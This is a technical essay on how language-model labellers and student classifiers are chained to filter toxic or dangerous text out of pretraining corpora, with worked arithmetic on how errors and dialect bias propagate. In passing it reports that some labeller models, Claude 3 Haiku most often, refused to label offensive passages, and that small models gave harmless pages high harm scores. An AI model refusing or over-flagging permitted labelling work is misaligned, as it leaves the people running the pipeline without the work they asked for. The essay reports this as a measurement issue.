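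The paper is inconsistent about who labelled what. The abstract mentions 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and a later passage mentions 10,000 "expert-annotated" ones. In the detailed description, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores a sample of FineWeb, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl. An appendix lists 39,000 training examples: 30,000 from FineWeb and 3,000 each from the forum 4chan, the machine-written ToxiGen set and Jigsaw's toxic comments. Jigsaw's raters therefore also play a small part in this chain.

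Maini and colleagues then combined two cheaper filters. One is a small classifier trained on the labelled examples. The other is the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, which received the same prompt as GPT-4o-mini but was not trained on its labels. Each document gets the higher of the two scores. The team chose this rule to catch as much unsafe text as possible, but a false alarm from either filter alone can raise a document's score.

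The team tested these filters and others on pages it had held back from training. In the first column of results, a page counts as unsafe if GPT-4o-mini gave it a score of 1 or more. In the second, the threshold is 3.

| Filter | Recall, 1 or more | Recall, 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the two | 95% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety model | 10% | 26% |
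| Word-based profanity checker | 3% | 9% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini. The team also had human scores for some pages but does not report how often they matched GPT-4o-mini's. Llama Guard scored poorly partly because it was not designed to flag mild swearing or a mention of alcohol.

The team also tried other small language models as labellers, and some gave odd scores. Llama 3.1-8B gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A smaller Llama model gave a regional climate forecast a 3 for financial advice and harmful activity, and the smallest Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. The prompt lists "financial advice" and "illegal activity" as sample reasons, so these models may have been repeating the prompt instead of judging the text.

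Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite flagged pages rather than simply deleting them. The model put pages scoring 1 to 3 into an educational style and turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. A wrong label can therefore replace a harmless page in the corpus with a lecture about harm.

### The same filter on another corpus

The team released a larger version of the small classifier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the 2026 project mentioned earlier, ran this larger version over a web corpus and had Claude Opus 4.6 check the results. Claude re-scored the documents with the top score, along with 1,000 documents that the classifier had given a 3 or 4. It lowered the score of 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s. All the re-scored documents came from the flagged group, so the audit cannot show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

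The excess could have come from GPT-4o-mini's labels, which may have been too severe, or from the classifier's training. Because most pages are safe, Maini and colleagues made errors on unsafe examples count 100 times as much as errors on safe ones when they trained the larger classifiers, which encourages over-flagging. Running GPT-4o-mini with the original prompt on the same documents would help to separate the two causes.

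The policy may also have caused some of the false alarms. Typical false alarms included domain-registration records, which often contain a person's name and address. The policy gives 5 points for disclosing personal information without consent. A labeller that applied this rule literally could give these records the top score, even though Claude judged them benign.

### Separating harm from talk about harm

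In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) prompt the labeller to classify each page as safe, "topical" or toxic for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. A topical page discusses the subject without promoting harm, and the policy lists clinical sexual-health resources as an example. A filter that removes only toxic pages should therefore keep the clinic's page.

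This project also has the clearest human check. Two in-house experts independently labelled 491 web pages, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Mendu and colleagues then ran their prompt on several language models and compared the results with the experts' labels for toxic pages.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni | 87% | 79% |
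| Gemini 2 Flash | 76% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 23% |
| A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 3% |
| Perspective (no prompt) | 80% | 51% |

The team had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni, which explains why the other models did worse. The size of the gap matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the labels later, because a published policy is of limited use if the model it was written for is no longer available. Only OpenAI provides access to GPT-4 Omni.

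GPT-4 Omni's figures probably overstate its performance somewhat. The team refined the prompt to improve its results on this evaluation set, though they mention a separate development portion. GPT-4 Omni also picked the candidate pages from a million random ones, using a broader prompt meant to catch anything remotely related to harm. That prompt found all of about 200 known examples, but any harmful page it missed among the million had little chance of reaching the experts.

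The second filter is HarmFormer, based on Longformer, a model designed for long documents. GPT-4 Omni labelled three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and the team kept a subset with fewer safe pages. The paper gives the subset's size as 258,000 but reports 253,000 training pages and 14,000 each for development and testing. Those three figures total 281,000 and fit the stated 90:5:5 split, so 258,000 is probably the mistake. HarmFormer reads 1,024 tokens, several times what Perspective apparently read, and assigns each page one of the three labels for each kind of harm.

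On test pages labelled by GPT-4 Omni, HarmFormer found 81% of the toxic pages, but only 44% of those toxic for hate or violence. Most of its false positives were news-like pages that report a hateful statement or violent act without endorsing it. GPT-4 Omni also had trouble with these pages, and Mendu and colleagues trace part of HarmFormer's error to the labels. This is one of the few documented cases of the same mistake in both the labeller and the classifier.

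Both stages were also tested on OpenAI's public moderation set, which contains 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless short texts whose labels came from neither stage. The last column can be calculated from the other two columns and these counts.

| System | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni with the prompt | 72% | 91% | 16% |
| HarmFormer | 64% | 84% | 21% |
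| Perspective | 82% | 55% | 5% |

HarmFormer does worse than its teacher on both counts. Mendu and colleagues conclude that both of their systems outperform Perspective, and they do on a measure that weighs precision and recall equally. A developer who mainly wants to avoid discarding harmless pages could reasonably conclude the opposite, though rates on short texts may not hold for web pages. Nobody in the project trained a foundation model on a corpus filtered by HarmFormer, so this chain ends at the second filter.

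### Filters for weapons knowledge

Some developers filter for dangerous knowledge instead of offensive language. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team compared two classifiers that work from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what counts as harmful. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the rules in its prompt, and the other was a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. The study refers to an earlier Anthropic paper for details and does not give the number of examples or identify who or what labelled them, so it does not by itself confirm that the small model learned from a language model's labels.

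The team had no labelled documents for testing, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions counted as harmless, and answers to questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, counted as harmful. Claude scored 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the small model scored 0.94.

The labellers ranked differently on real data. Claude was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second check in addition to the small model. Models trained on the data filtered this way knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small model alone reduced that knowledge. The team suggests this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A labeller's score on text written by a language model, here the labeller itself, is evidently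 a poor basis for choosing it.

The final filter used only the small model, with a threshold of 0.939. The team chose this threshold by training models at several thresholds and comparing what the models had learned. People also reviewed samples of flagged text and found that they matched the intended category, but the study reports no count. Because this review covered only flagged text, it could not show what the filter had missed.

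In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the language model differently, having Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents linked to WMDP. Any document in the corpus containing at least two of those terms went to a second stage, where a small classifier, ModernBERT, determined whether it was removed. ModernBERT was trained on 198,184 documents, with labels from experts for the biology examples and from a language model for the general text.

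In practice, the word list did most of the filtering. The team used it without the classifier for the main part of pretraining, where it removed 8.42% of documents. For the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, the team tried both methods. The list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%. ModernBERT therefore classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless, but it wasn't used to restore such documents in the main part of pretraining. "Pathogen" is one of the listed terms, so one more technical word might be enough to get the clinic's page removed. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred over-filtering to missing dangerous text.

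### Fifteen passages behind a nine-language filter

Other projects can also reuse the labels. Arnett and colleagues, who built the small filter Celadon described earlier, published the two million labelled passages as a dataset called ToxicCommons. The passages come from old books and newspapers in nine languages. Llama 3.1 scored each from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence. The human input to these labels was the 15 passages the team scored by hand.

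The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, used these labels to train new classifiers. Celadon has no part in this chain:

15 human-scored passages → Llama 3.1 → Apertus's classifiers → corpus → Apertus

The two teams set very different thresholds for toxicity. Arnett and colleagues added up the five scores and treated a total of 3 or less as not toxic, unless it came from a single score of 3. They rewrote only passages with a total of 7 or more. The Apertus team had few toxic examples, so it counted any total above 0 as toxic. It would therefore train its classifier to flag a passage that scored 1 for violence and 0 for everything else, which Arnett and colleagues would treat as harmless.

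That difference affects many passages, because Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any description of violent events. In the data used to train Celadon, 36% of passages have a violence score above 0. About half have a score above 0 in at least one category, which is enough for Apertus's rule to call them toxic, so roughly seven in ten of these toxic passages have a violence score above 0. The Apertus team drew its own samples for each language, and its proportions may differ, but its classifiers could have learned to recognise accounts of battles and crimes in nineteenth-century newspapers at least as well as abuse on the modern web.

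The team ran the classifiers on web text in English, seven other European languages and Chinese, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. A quota limits the damage from over-broad labels, since a page that mentions a battle is kept if enough other pages score higher. But the training labels marked a mild passage and a call for violence as equally toxic, so the worst documents do not necessarily score highest. The quota is also the same however much harmful text a language contains. If 1% of the documents in a language are harmful, at least four-fifths of those removed are harmless.

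The kind of toxicity being labelled also differs between languages. ToxicCommons contains no Chinese, so the team added Chinese comments labelled for toxicity related to sexuality. The team left most English text unfiltered in the first stage of training, because all the English web text at that stage came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text that they considered clean enough already.

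### A labeller that sees only flagged text

For *ChineseWebText 2.0*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) first trained a fastText classifier on four existing Chinese toxicity datasets and some web text they presumed harmless. They used the classifier to score part of their corpus. Every text that scored above 0.5 then went to Qwen2.5-32B, which labelled it toxic or benign. The team added the labelled texts to the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process once.

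This is an efficient way to remove false positives, because Qwen, which takes more compute to run, checks only the text that the first classifier has flagged. It does little for false negatives, because Qwen never checks text that the first classifier scores too low to flag, such as a coded insult given a score of 0.2.

The published test leaves the number of toxic texts the classifier missed very uncertain. People labelled 600 texts, and the classifier was right on 251 of 300 "toxic" texts and 293 of 300 "benign" ones. If "toxic" and "benign" were the people's labels, recall was 84%. But the paper's formulas imply that they were the classifier's labels, in which case about 2% of the texts it passed were toxic. Since the texts it flagged make up less than 0.1% of the corpus by size, it would have missed nearly all the toxic text. The description of the test set fits the first reading better.

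The table below gathers the main facts about each filter. Anthropic's study leaves the most blanks.

| Filter | First labeller | Labelled sample | Second filter | Human check | Rule for acting on a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining* | GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 to 39,000 (accounts differ) | Small classifier plus Qwen 2.5-7B | No agreement figure | Rewrite at 1 to 3, refusal dialogue at 4 or 5 |
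| HarmFormer | GPT-4 Omni | 253,000 training pages | Longformer | 491 pages | One of three labels for each harm |
| Anthropic, weapons | Not given | Not given | Small language model | Review of flagged text | Score above 0.939 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Llama 3.3 70B for the word list | 24,453 documents for the list | Word list, then ModernBERT in some runs | Expert labels on biology documents | Two listed terms, then the classifier's score where used |
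| Apertus | Llama 3.1 | Drawn from 2 million passages | One classifier per language | 15 passages | Top 5% in each language |
| *ChineseWebText 2.0* | Qwen2.5-32B | Texts scoring above 0.5 | fastText | 600 texts | Toxicity label and score left to users |

### What a language model adds to the errors

A language model with open weights has an advantage over Perspective because anyone who keeps the weights, prompt and settings can run the same labeller years later, so drift need not be a problem. Arnett and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 partly for this reason. Users of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Omni have no such guarantee and depend on OpenAI much as Perspective's users depended on Jigsaw.

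A language model may also refuse to label a text because it is offensive, which Perspective would not do. Arnett and colleagues compared three candidates and found that Claude 3 Haiku refused most often. Claude 3 Haiku also gave the top score to many passages that people had scored lower, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. The refused texts are probably mostly the most offensive ones, so a developer who drops them from the sample would remove some of the examples most needed to train the second filter.

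Small changes to the prompt can also shift the scores. When Arnett and colleagues added sample answers to their prompt, the models gave higher toxicity ratings, sometimes without good reason. Maini and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Llama models' answers did not follow the required format. They fixed this by writing the start of each answer themselves, which left the model no room to reason before giving a score.

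The way a model is meant to score can influence the human reference labels. The people who scored the 15 passages for ToxicCommons disregarded slurs and offensive terms, to match how the language models were supposed to score. This was sensible, since old texts use many words that are now offensive, but agreement between Llama 3.1 and these scores cannot show whether ignoring slurs was right.

Bias against dialects and identity groups is largely unmeasured in these pipelines. Maini and colleagues, Mendu and colleagues, and Anthropic's team do not break down their errors by dialect or by the group a page is about. The nearest recent evidence is the 2026 dialect audit of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, described earlier. Unlike a prompted language model, that endpoint does not follow a developer's written policy, so the model's errors could differ in size or direction. Researchers could measure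 them with little effort by running the same kind of paired test on the published prompts.

Using several labellers may reduce the effect of any one labeller's bias. *ExpGuard* (2026), a project on moderating specialised questions and answers, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max sort each text into one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful". Its developers chose models from three companies so that all three would be less likely to misread the same technical term, such as a "haircut" in finance. Each model had to explain its reading before giving a label. The method should help with isolated misunderstandings, but it would help less with a prejudice that all three models had picked up from similar web text, because they would agree on the wrong label.

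Outsiders cannot run any of these checks when a developer keeps the policy private. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of sexual and otherwise unsuitable text from a pretraining corpus, but its account of the filtering does not name a labeller, prompt or threshold, so readers cannot tell from it whether the filter is part of a chain.

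## How errors combine from one stage to the next

In a two-stage chain, the second filter learns from the first labeller's output and can copy, reduce or add to its mistakes, so neither stage's error rate is the error rate of the whole chain. Simple arithmetic can combine the two rates under one assumption, but that assumption often fails. How it fails determines whether the second filter does better or worse than the first labeller.

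### Two routes to a flag

As before, Y is the true answer, A the first labeller and B the second filter. The calculation needs four rates:

- a is A's recall.
- b is A's false positive rate.
- s1 is the chance that B flags a page that A labels harmful.
- s0 is the chance that B flags a page that A labels harmless.

A developer who tests B against A's labels measures s1 and s0. For pages that A never scored, the relevant label is the one A would have given.

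The assumption is that B depends on Y only through A. Among the pages that A labels harmful, B must flag the truly harmful ones and the harmless ones at the same rate, and the same must hold among the pages that A passes.

A truly harmful page can then end up flagged in two ways. Either A labels it harmful and B agrees, which has probability a·s1, or A misses it and B flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − a)·s0. Harmless pages have the same two routes, with b in place of a:

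overall recall = a·s1 + (1 − a)·s0

overall false positive rate = b·s1 + (1 − b)·s0

Subtracting one from the other leaves

recall − false positive rate = (a − b)(s1 − s0)

This difference measures how well a filter separates harmful pages from harmless ones. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that flags at random. If the assumption holds, B cannot separate the two kinds of page better than A, because s1 − s0 is at most 1.

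Suppose A has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and B is a fairly faithful copy, with s1 = 0.90 and s0 = 0.03. Overall recall is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.726. The overall false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0735. In a million pages with a base rate of 1%, the counts are:

| | A labels harmful | of which B flags | A labels harmless | of which B flags | Flagged in all |
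|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmful pages | 8,000 | 7,200 | 2,000 | 60 | 7,260 |
| 990,000 harmless pages | 49,500 | 44,550 | 940,500 | 28,215 | 72,765 |

Only 7,260 of the 80,025 flagged pages are harmful, a precision of about 9%. A alone would have had a precision of 14%. About three-fifths of the false alarms are A's mistakes that B repeated, and the rest are B's own.

Testing B against A's labels would hide nearly all of these errors. B agrees with A on 97% of the million pages, and 65% of the pages B flags are also harmful according to A's labels. A developer without human labels might therefore report 65% precision for a filter whose true precision is 9%.

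HarmFormer, the filter trained on GPT-4 Omni's labels, is a rough real example. On OpenAI's moderation set, the difference between recall and false positive rate was 0.75 for GPT-4 Omni and 0.63 for HarmFormer. Under the assumption, HarmFormer's two rates would require s1 to be about 0.92 and s0 about 0.08. Both values are plausible, but they don't confirm the assumption, because the formulas have two unknowns and there are only two figures to fit them to.

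### How a gap between groups shrinks or grows

Suppose A wrongly flags 15% of harmless pages in one dialect, compared with 5% of other harmless pages. If B flags pages with the same label from A at the same rate in both groups, the dialect's final false positive rate is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.1605. The gap between the groups is 0.10 after A and 0.087 after B. The gap is multiplied by s1 − s0, here 0.87, because B copies A's labels imperfectly, which weakens A's bias along with the other patterns in those labels.

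B may treat the groups differently, though. A is three times as likely to label a harmless page harmful if it is in dialect, so dialect words help predict A's labels. A lightweight classifier that relies on individual words can learn this pattern. It will then score dialect pages higher in general, including those that A would have passed.

If s0 rises from 0.03 to 0.06 for the dialect group, its final rate is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.06 = 0.186. The gap is then 0.1125, wider than the one A produced. With these numbers, the final gap exceeds A's once s0 for the dialect group rises above about 0.045. A chain can therefore reduce or increase a bias, and a fairly small change in how B treats pages that A passed can determine which happens.

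Whether the chain appears to widen or narrow the bias can also depend on how the bias is measured. After A, harmless dialect pages were 3 times as likely to be flagged as other harmless pages. After B, they were 2.2 times as likely without the dialect cue and 2.5 times as likely with it. With the cue, the chain narrowed the ratio between the two flagging rates but widened the difference between them. The difference is more informative about how much text a group loses.

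With the same numbers, removing A's bias would reduce the gap more than removing B's cue. The gap would fall to 0.0285 if the developer removed only A's bias, but would only come back to 0.087 if the developer removed only B's cue.

### Random mistakes

Two labellers with the same 5% false positive rate can affect B very differently. If A's mistakes fall at random, about 50 of every 1,000 harmless sexual-health pages in the sample carry the wrong label, and B has no pattern to learn that separates them from the other 950. If the mistakes concentrate on these pages, 800 of the 1,000 might carry the wrong label, and B learns the mistake, as with the clinic's page.

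Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out the random case. In their model, each training label flips with a probability that depends only on the true class. A truly harmful page becomes "harmless" with probability 1 − a, and a harmless page becomes "harmful" with probability b. If η is the true probability that a page is harmful, given its text, the probability that its noisy label is "harmful" is

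η′ = (a − b)·η + b

As long as a is greater than b, η′ rises with η. A classifier that learns η′ perfectly therefore ranks pages in the correct order, and the noise only moves the cut-off. With a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, a filter that flags pages with η′ above 0.5 flags those with η above 0.6. The developer can undo the shift by lowering the cut-off on η′ to 0.425. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues' methods still classified more than 88% of examples correctly.

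A student can be more accurate than its noisy teacher. B reads the page itself as well as learning from A's labels, so it can disagree with A mostly where A is wrong, which the two-stage formulas assume does not happen. Suppose B repeats only 30% of A's false alarms, instead of 90%, and catches half of the harmful pages that A missed. With the other rates unchanged, overall recall is 0.82 and the false positive rate is 0.0435, both better than A's.

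Deep networks tolerate a lot of label noise, even when it has some structure. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) tested networks on handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, skewing the noise towards particular wrong digits, such as those most easily confused with the right one. The networks performed about as well as they did with noise spread evenly across digits, until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

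Simple models have weaker guarantees against label noise. According to *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), even mild random noise can reduce a linear model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing. That is a worst case, and fastText, which is close to a linear model, often works well in practice. But developers can't assume that every student model will average out its teacher's mistakes.

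### Mistakes that depend on the page

Real labellers make mistakes at different rates on different kinds of page. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets the error rates vary from page to page. The formula for η′ has the same form, but the values of a and b now depend on the page.

One of their results is that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels if harmful and harmless labels are equally likely to flip on any given page and the flip rate is below one half everywhere. But if the highest flip rate is 45%, a student's excess error on the true labels can be ten times its excess error on the noisy ones.

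However, the result holds only for a cut-off of 0.5. For any other cut-off t on the true probability, the matching cut-off on the noisy probability is t + f·(1 − 2t), where f is the page's flip rate. Because f varies between pages, no single cut-off on B's scores is then right for all of them.

Developers often choose low cut-offs to catch more harmful text, but a low cut-off can amplify errors from an earlier stage. Suppose classifier A wrongly flags a quarter of harmless sexual-health pages, and classifier B, trained on A's labels, cannot distinguish that quarter from the rest. If B learns the noisy probabilities perfectly, it gives every one of these pages a score of 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 then keeps them all and eliminates A's bias, while a cut-off of 0.2 removes them all, raising the false positive rate from 25% at the first stage to 100% at the second.

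The calculation shows how a low cut-off, such as the 0.2 used by WanJuan-CC's pornography filter, can amplify an error that B would otherwise have averaged out. It does not describe that filter, because the filter's scores were probably not accurate probabilities and its developers had changed the balance of the training sample.

When A is wrong about most pages of some kind, no cut-off near 0.5 helps, because the noisy labels favour the wrong class. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what any learner can do in this case. Let ε be the share of items whose noisy labels are misleading or carry too little information. With two classes, any method that sees only noisy labels will, in the worst case, have an error rate at least ε/2 higher than the best possible classifier's. If A misjudges kinds of page that make up 2% of the corpus, the worst-case extra error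 is at least one percentage point, and more labels from A will not remove it.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the simplest approach, training as if the labels were correct, comes close to this limit. They used it to train a linear classifier on features from a pretrained model and got the best result to date on CIFAR-N, a benchmark of mislabelled images. This suggests that a more sophisticated algorithm might not have helped developers who ignored label noise very much. It also weakens the hope that an algorithm could replace human labels.

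### When the student copies the teacher

Perspective, or a language model with fixed settings, gives the same page the same label every time. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when one model labels data for another, its error on a given page is fixed rather than random. The effect on the student, the model trained on those labels, depends on whether it can find a pattern in the errors.

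Their analysis depends on each page's neighbours, meaning pages that the student treats as similar. If a mislabelled page has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student cannot reproduce the mistake without getting the neighbours wrong too, so it tends to correct the mistake. If the neighbours are also mislabelled, the student can repeat the mistake and still match their labels. The clinic's page has mislabelled neighbours when A overrates sexual-health writing in general.

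The student's design also matters. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words, but one that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences learns something closer to sentiment and outperforms the teacher.

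OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested how the pattern of errors in labels affects classifiers trained on them. The researchers trained weak classifiers on 10,000 science questions, had them label another 13,000, and trained stronger classifiers on those labels. The stronger classifiers barely improved on the weak ones when they could reproduce the weak ones' errors exactly, but they did much better than their labels when the labels were just as inaccurate and the errors were random.

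The researchers also added the teacher's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. On the unmodified tasks, ordinary training had closed about a fifth of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels. With the answers added, it closed 0.2%. In further tests, they kept the number of errors fixed but placed them all on the longest questions, and students learned that pattern quickly.

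Dialect and identity terms are easy patterns of this kind. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that had learned a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph when identifying a bird's species. The minority group, in their terms, is the set of images on which the cue fails. In theory, the student's advantage over the teacher shrinks with the square of the difference between the minority group's share of the teacher's training data and its share of the data the teacher labels. If the difference is large enough, the advantage can vanish however much data the teacher labels.

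Their experiments on four image datasets fit the theory. When the teacher had seen few minority images, students gained most from data that also contained few minority images, and gained less as the minority share rose to one half. A developer who adds more dialect pages to the sample that A labels may therefore benefit less than expected, because A's labels are worst on those pages.

These students were stronger than their teachers, but a second filter is usually weaker than the first labeller. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which training a weaker model to copy a stronger one hurt minority groups. Consistent with this, Jigsaw's distilled models did almost as well as their teacher on ordinary comments but much worse on HateCheck.

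Some evidence suggests that language models' labelling errors are systematic. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, reports that the models' biases point in the same direction across datasets and prompts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that three models all leaned towards neutral labels when classifying opinions on abortion, with each of four prompting methods. That test used only 280 tweets on one topic, but random noise is unlikely to produce the same lean across different models and prompts.

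### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, it is possible to correct for them. The simplest correction applies to counts. When A flags a share q of a sample, the true share of harmful pages is

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

In the worked example, A flags 57,500 of a million pages, so q is 0.0575 and the formula gives the correct p of 1%. This estimate is very sensitive to b. A developer who believed that b was 0.04 instead of 0.05 would get 2.3%, and one who believed it was 0.0575 would conclude that the corpus contained nothing harmful. Even a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 harmless pages would leave b uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way.

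A similar correction works during training. A training procedure assigns each prediction a penalty, called the loss, which depends on the label. Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss L with a weighted combination of the losses for both labels:

- if A's label is "harmful", use [(1 − b)·L(harmful) − (1 − a)·L(harmless)] / (a − b)
- if A's label is "harmless", use [a·L(harmless) − b·L(harmful)] / (a − b)

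With a = 0.80 and b = 0.05, a page labelled "harmful" counts as 1.27 harmful pages minus 0.27 of a harmless page. Averaged over A's random mistakes, these penalties equal the penalties the true labels would have given. Because the calculation divides by a − b, noisier labels make the penalties vary more, so B needs more labels.

Nearly all such methods need the error rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies as the practical obstacle. Earlier researchers either assumed they knew the rates or estimated them from clean labels, from several noisy labels per item, or by making further assumptions. The paper aims to remove the need for the rates. Zhu and colleagues' limit would still apply, because it covers every learner that sees only noisy labels.

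Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, showed how to estimate A's error rates without clean labels. If A's mistakes are random, even the most obviously harmless page has a chance b of being labelled harmful. The lowest probability of a harmful label that B predicts for any page is therefore an estimate of b. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* applies this general approach to neural networks, estimating the rates and then correcting the loss.

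The estimate is wrong when the labeller's mistakes are systematic. A labeller that overrates sexual-health pages may almost never flag a bread recipe. The lowest probability in the corpus would then be close to zero, so the developer would conclude that A raises almost no false alarms, and the correction would not change how the clinic's page is classified.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a version of the loss correction that uses separate error rates for each item. This version gives the right penalties on average, but a developer who knew A's error rate on every page would hardly need it. A workable compromise is to measure the rates by group or by kind of page. Suppose a dialect page has a 25% chance of getting the label "harmful" from A. The corrected probability that the page is harmful is 27% with the general b of 0.05, but 15% with the dialect's b of 0.15.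 Measuring the dialect's b requires human reference labels on dialect pages.

Without such labels, an attempt to make B fair can make it perform worse. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example with two groups. The first group's labels are all correct, but 70% of the truly negative examples in the second group are labelled positive. Without a fairness rule, a classifier could get every example in the first group right. Requiring equal recall in both groups, as measured by the faulty labels, cut its recall in the first group to 50%. A developer who uses A's labels to equalise B's error rates across dialects runs the same risk.

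### Filters side by side

Pipelines often run several filters and remove anything that any of them flags. If two filters have recalls r₁ and r₂ and make their mistakes independently, the combination misses a harmful page only when both miss it:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

The same formula gives the combined false positive rate. The table uses two filters, each with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

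| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Remove if either flags | 96% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Remove only if both flag | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |

Adding a filter under the "either" rule can never lower recall or the false positive rate. Five such filters would remove 23% of harmless pages. The "both" rule has the opposite effect, and *Deep Ignorance* used it in the runs where a classifier had to confirm the word list's matches.

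Filters rarely make independent mistakes. The two filters combined in *Safety Pretraining* found 75% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or more. They would have found 85% if their mistakes had been independent, but they tended to miss the same pages. Two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments are likely to overlap in what they miss and in what they wrongly flag.

Filters built for different purposes overlap less than filters built for the same purpose. *Dolma* reports the surprising finding that its quality, toxicity and deduplication filters removed largely different text, so each added substantially to the total loss. The stricter toxicity threshold would therefore have left too little text, because it would have removed 29% to 35% instead of 5.5% to 7.3%.

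A single filter can also contain an "either" rule. For *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022), a collection of prompts and images from an image generator, the team scored each prompt with the higher of two Detoxify scores, "toxic" and "sexually explicit". They checked 2,000 prompts by hand and found a precision of 36% at a threshold of 0.5. A separate image detector, which added up the scores for three unsafe categories, had a precision of 32% on 5,000 images.

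Their recall figures also depended heavily on the test sample. Half of each sample consisted of items the detector had flagged, and on those samples recall was 96% for prompts and 97% for pictures. After the team adjusted for the many unflagged items in the full collection, recall fell to 67% for prompts and 30% for pictures.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Individual fairness requires that similar individuals have similar chances of each outcome. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that several classifiers can each meet this requirement while the rule "accept if any of them accepts" does not. The paper's example is a student who applies to several colleges and needs one offer. The equivalent for a web page is being flagged by at least one filter.

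Suppose two harmless pages are similar enough that their chances of removal should differ by at most 5 percentage points, and a filter flags one with probability 5% and the other with probability 10%. After two such independent filters, their chances of removal are 9.75% and 19%, a difference of 9.25 points. After five, the difference is about 18 points. With very many filters, the difference shrinks again because both pages are almost certain to be removed.

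Dwork and Ilvento identify a safe case, in which every item already has at least a 50% chance of a positive result and the added classifier also gives each item at least a 50% chance. Safety filters flag harmless pages far less often than that, so the safe case does not apply to these filters. The definition also assumes that each decision is partly random, but most filters always give the same page the same result. For filters, it makes more sense to read each probability as the share of many similar pages that the filter flags.

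Two groups with equal average acceptance rates can end up with unequal rates after repeated decisions. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a classifier accepts everyone in one group with probability 0.75. In the other group it accepts half the members with certainty and the rest with probability 0.5, which also averages 0.75. After two independent tries, the share accepted at least once is 0.9375 in the first group and 0.875 in the second. Similarly, two filters that show no gap between dialects when tested separately can produce one when combined. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless pages in both of two dialects, but the filters flag the same pages in one dialect and flag pages independently in the other, the combined rates are 5% and 9.75%.

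When filters run one after another, a page must pass all of them, so the survival rates multiply. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows that the limits on unfairness multiply too. If one group's pass rate is up to 1 + ε times another's at the first stage and up to 1 + δ times at the second, it is up to (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the other's for the whole pipeline. For example, if a filter passes 95% of harmless pages in general but 85% of those in a dialect, the ratio is 1.12. After a second filter with the same rates among the survivors, the ratio is 1.25.

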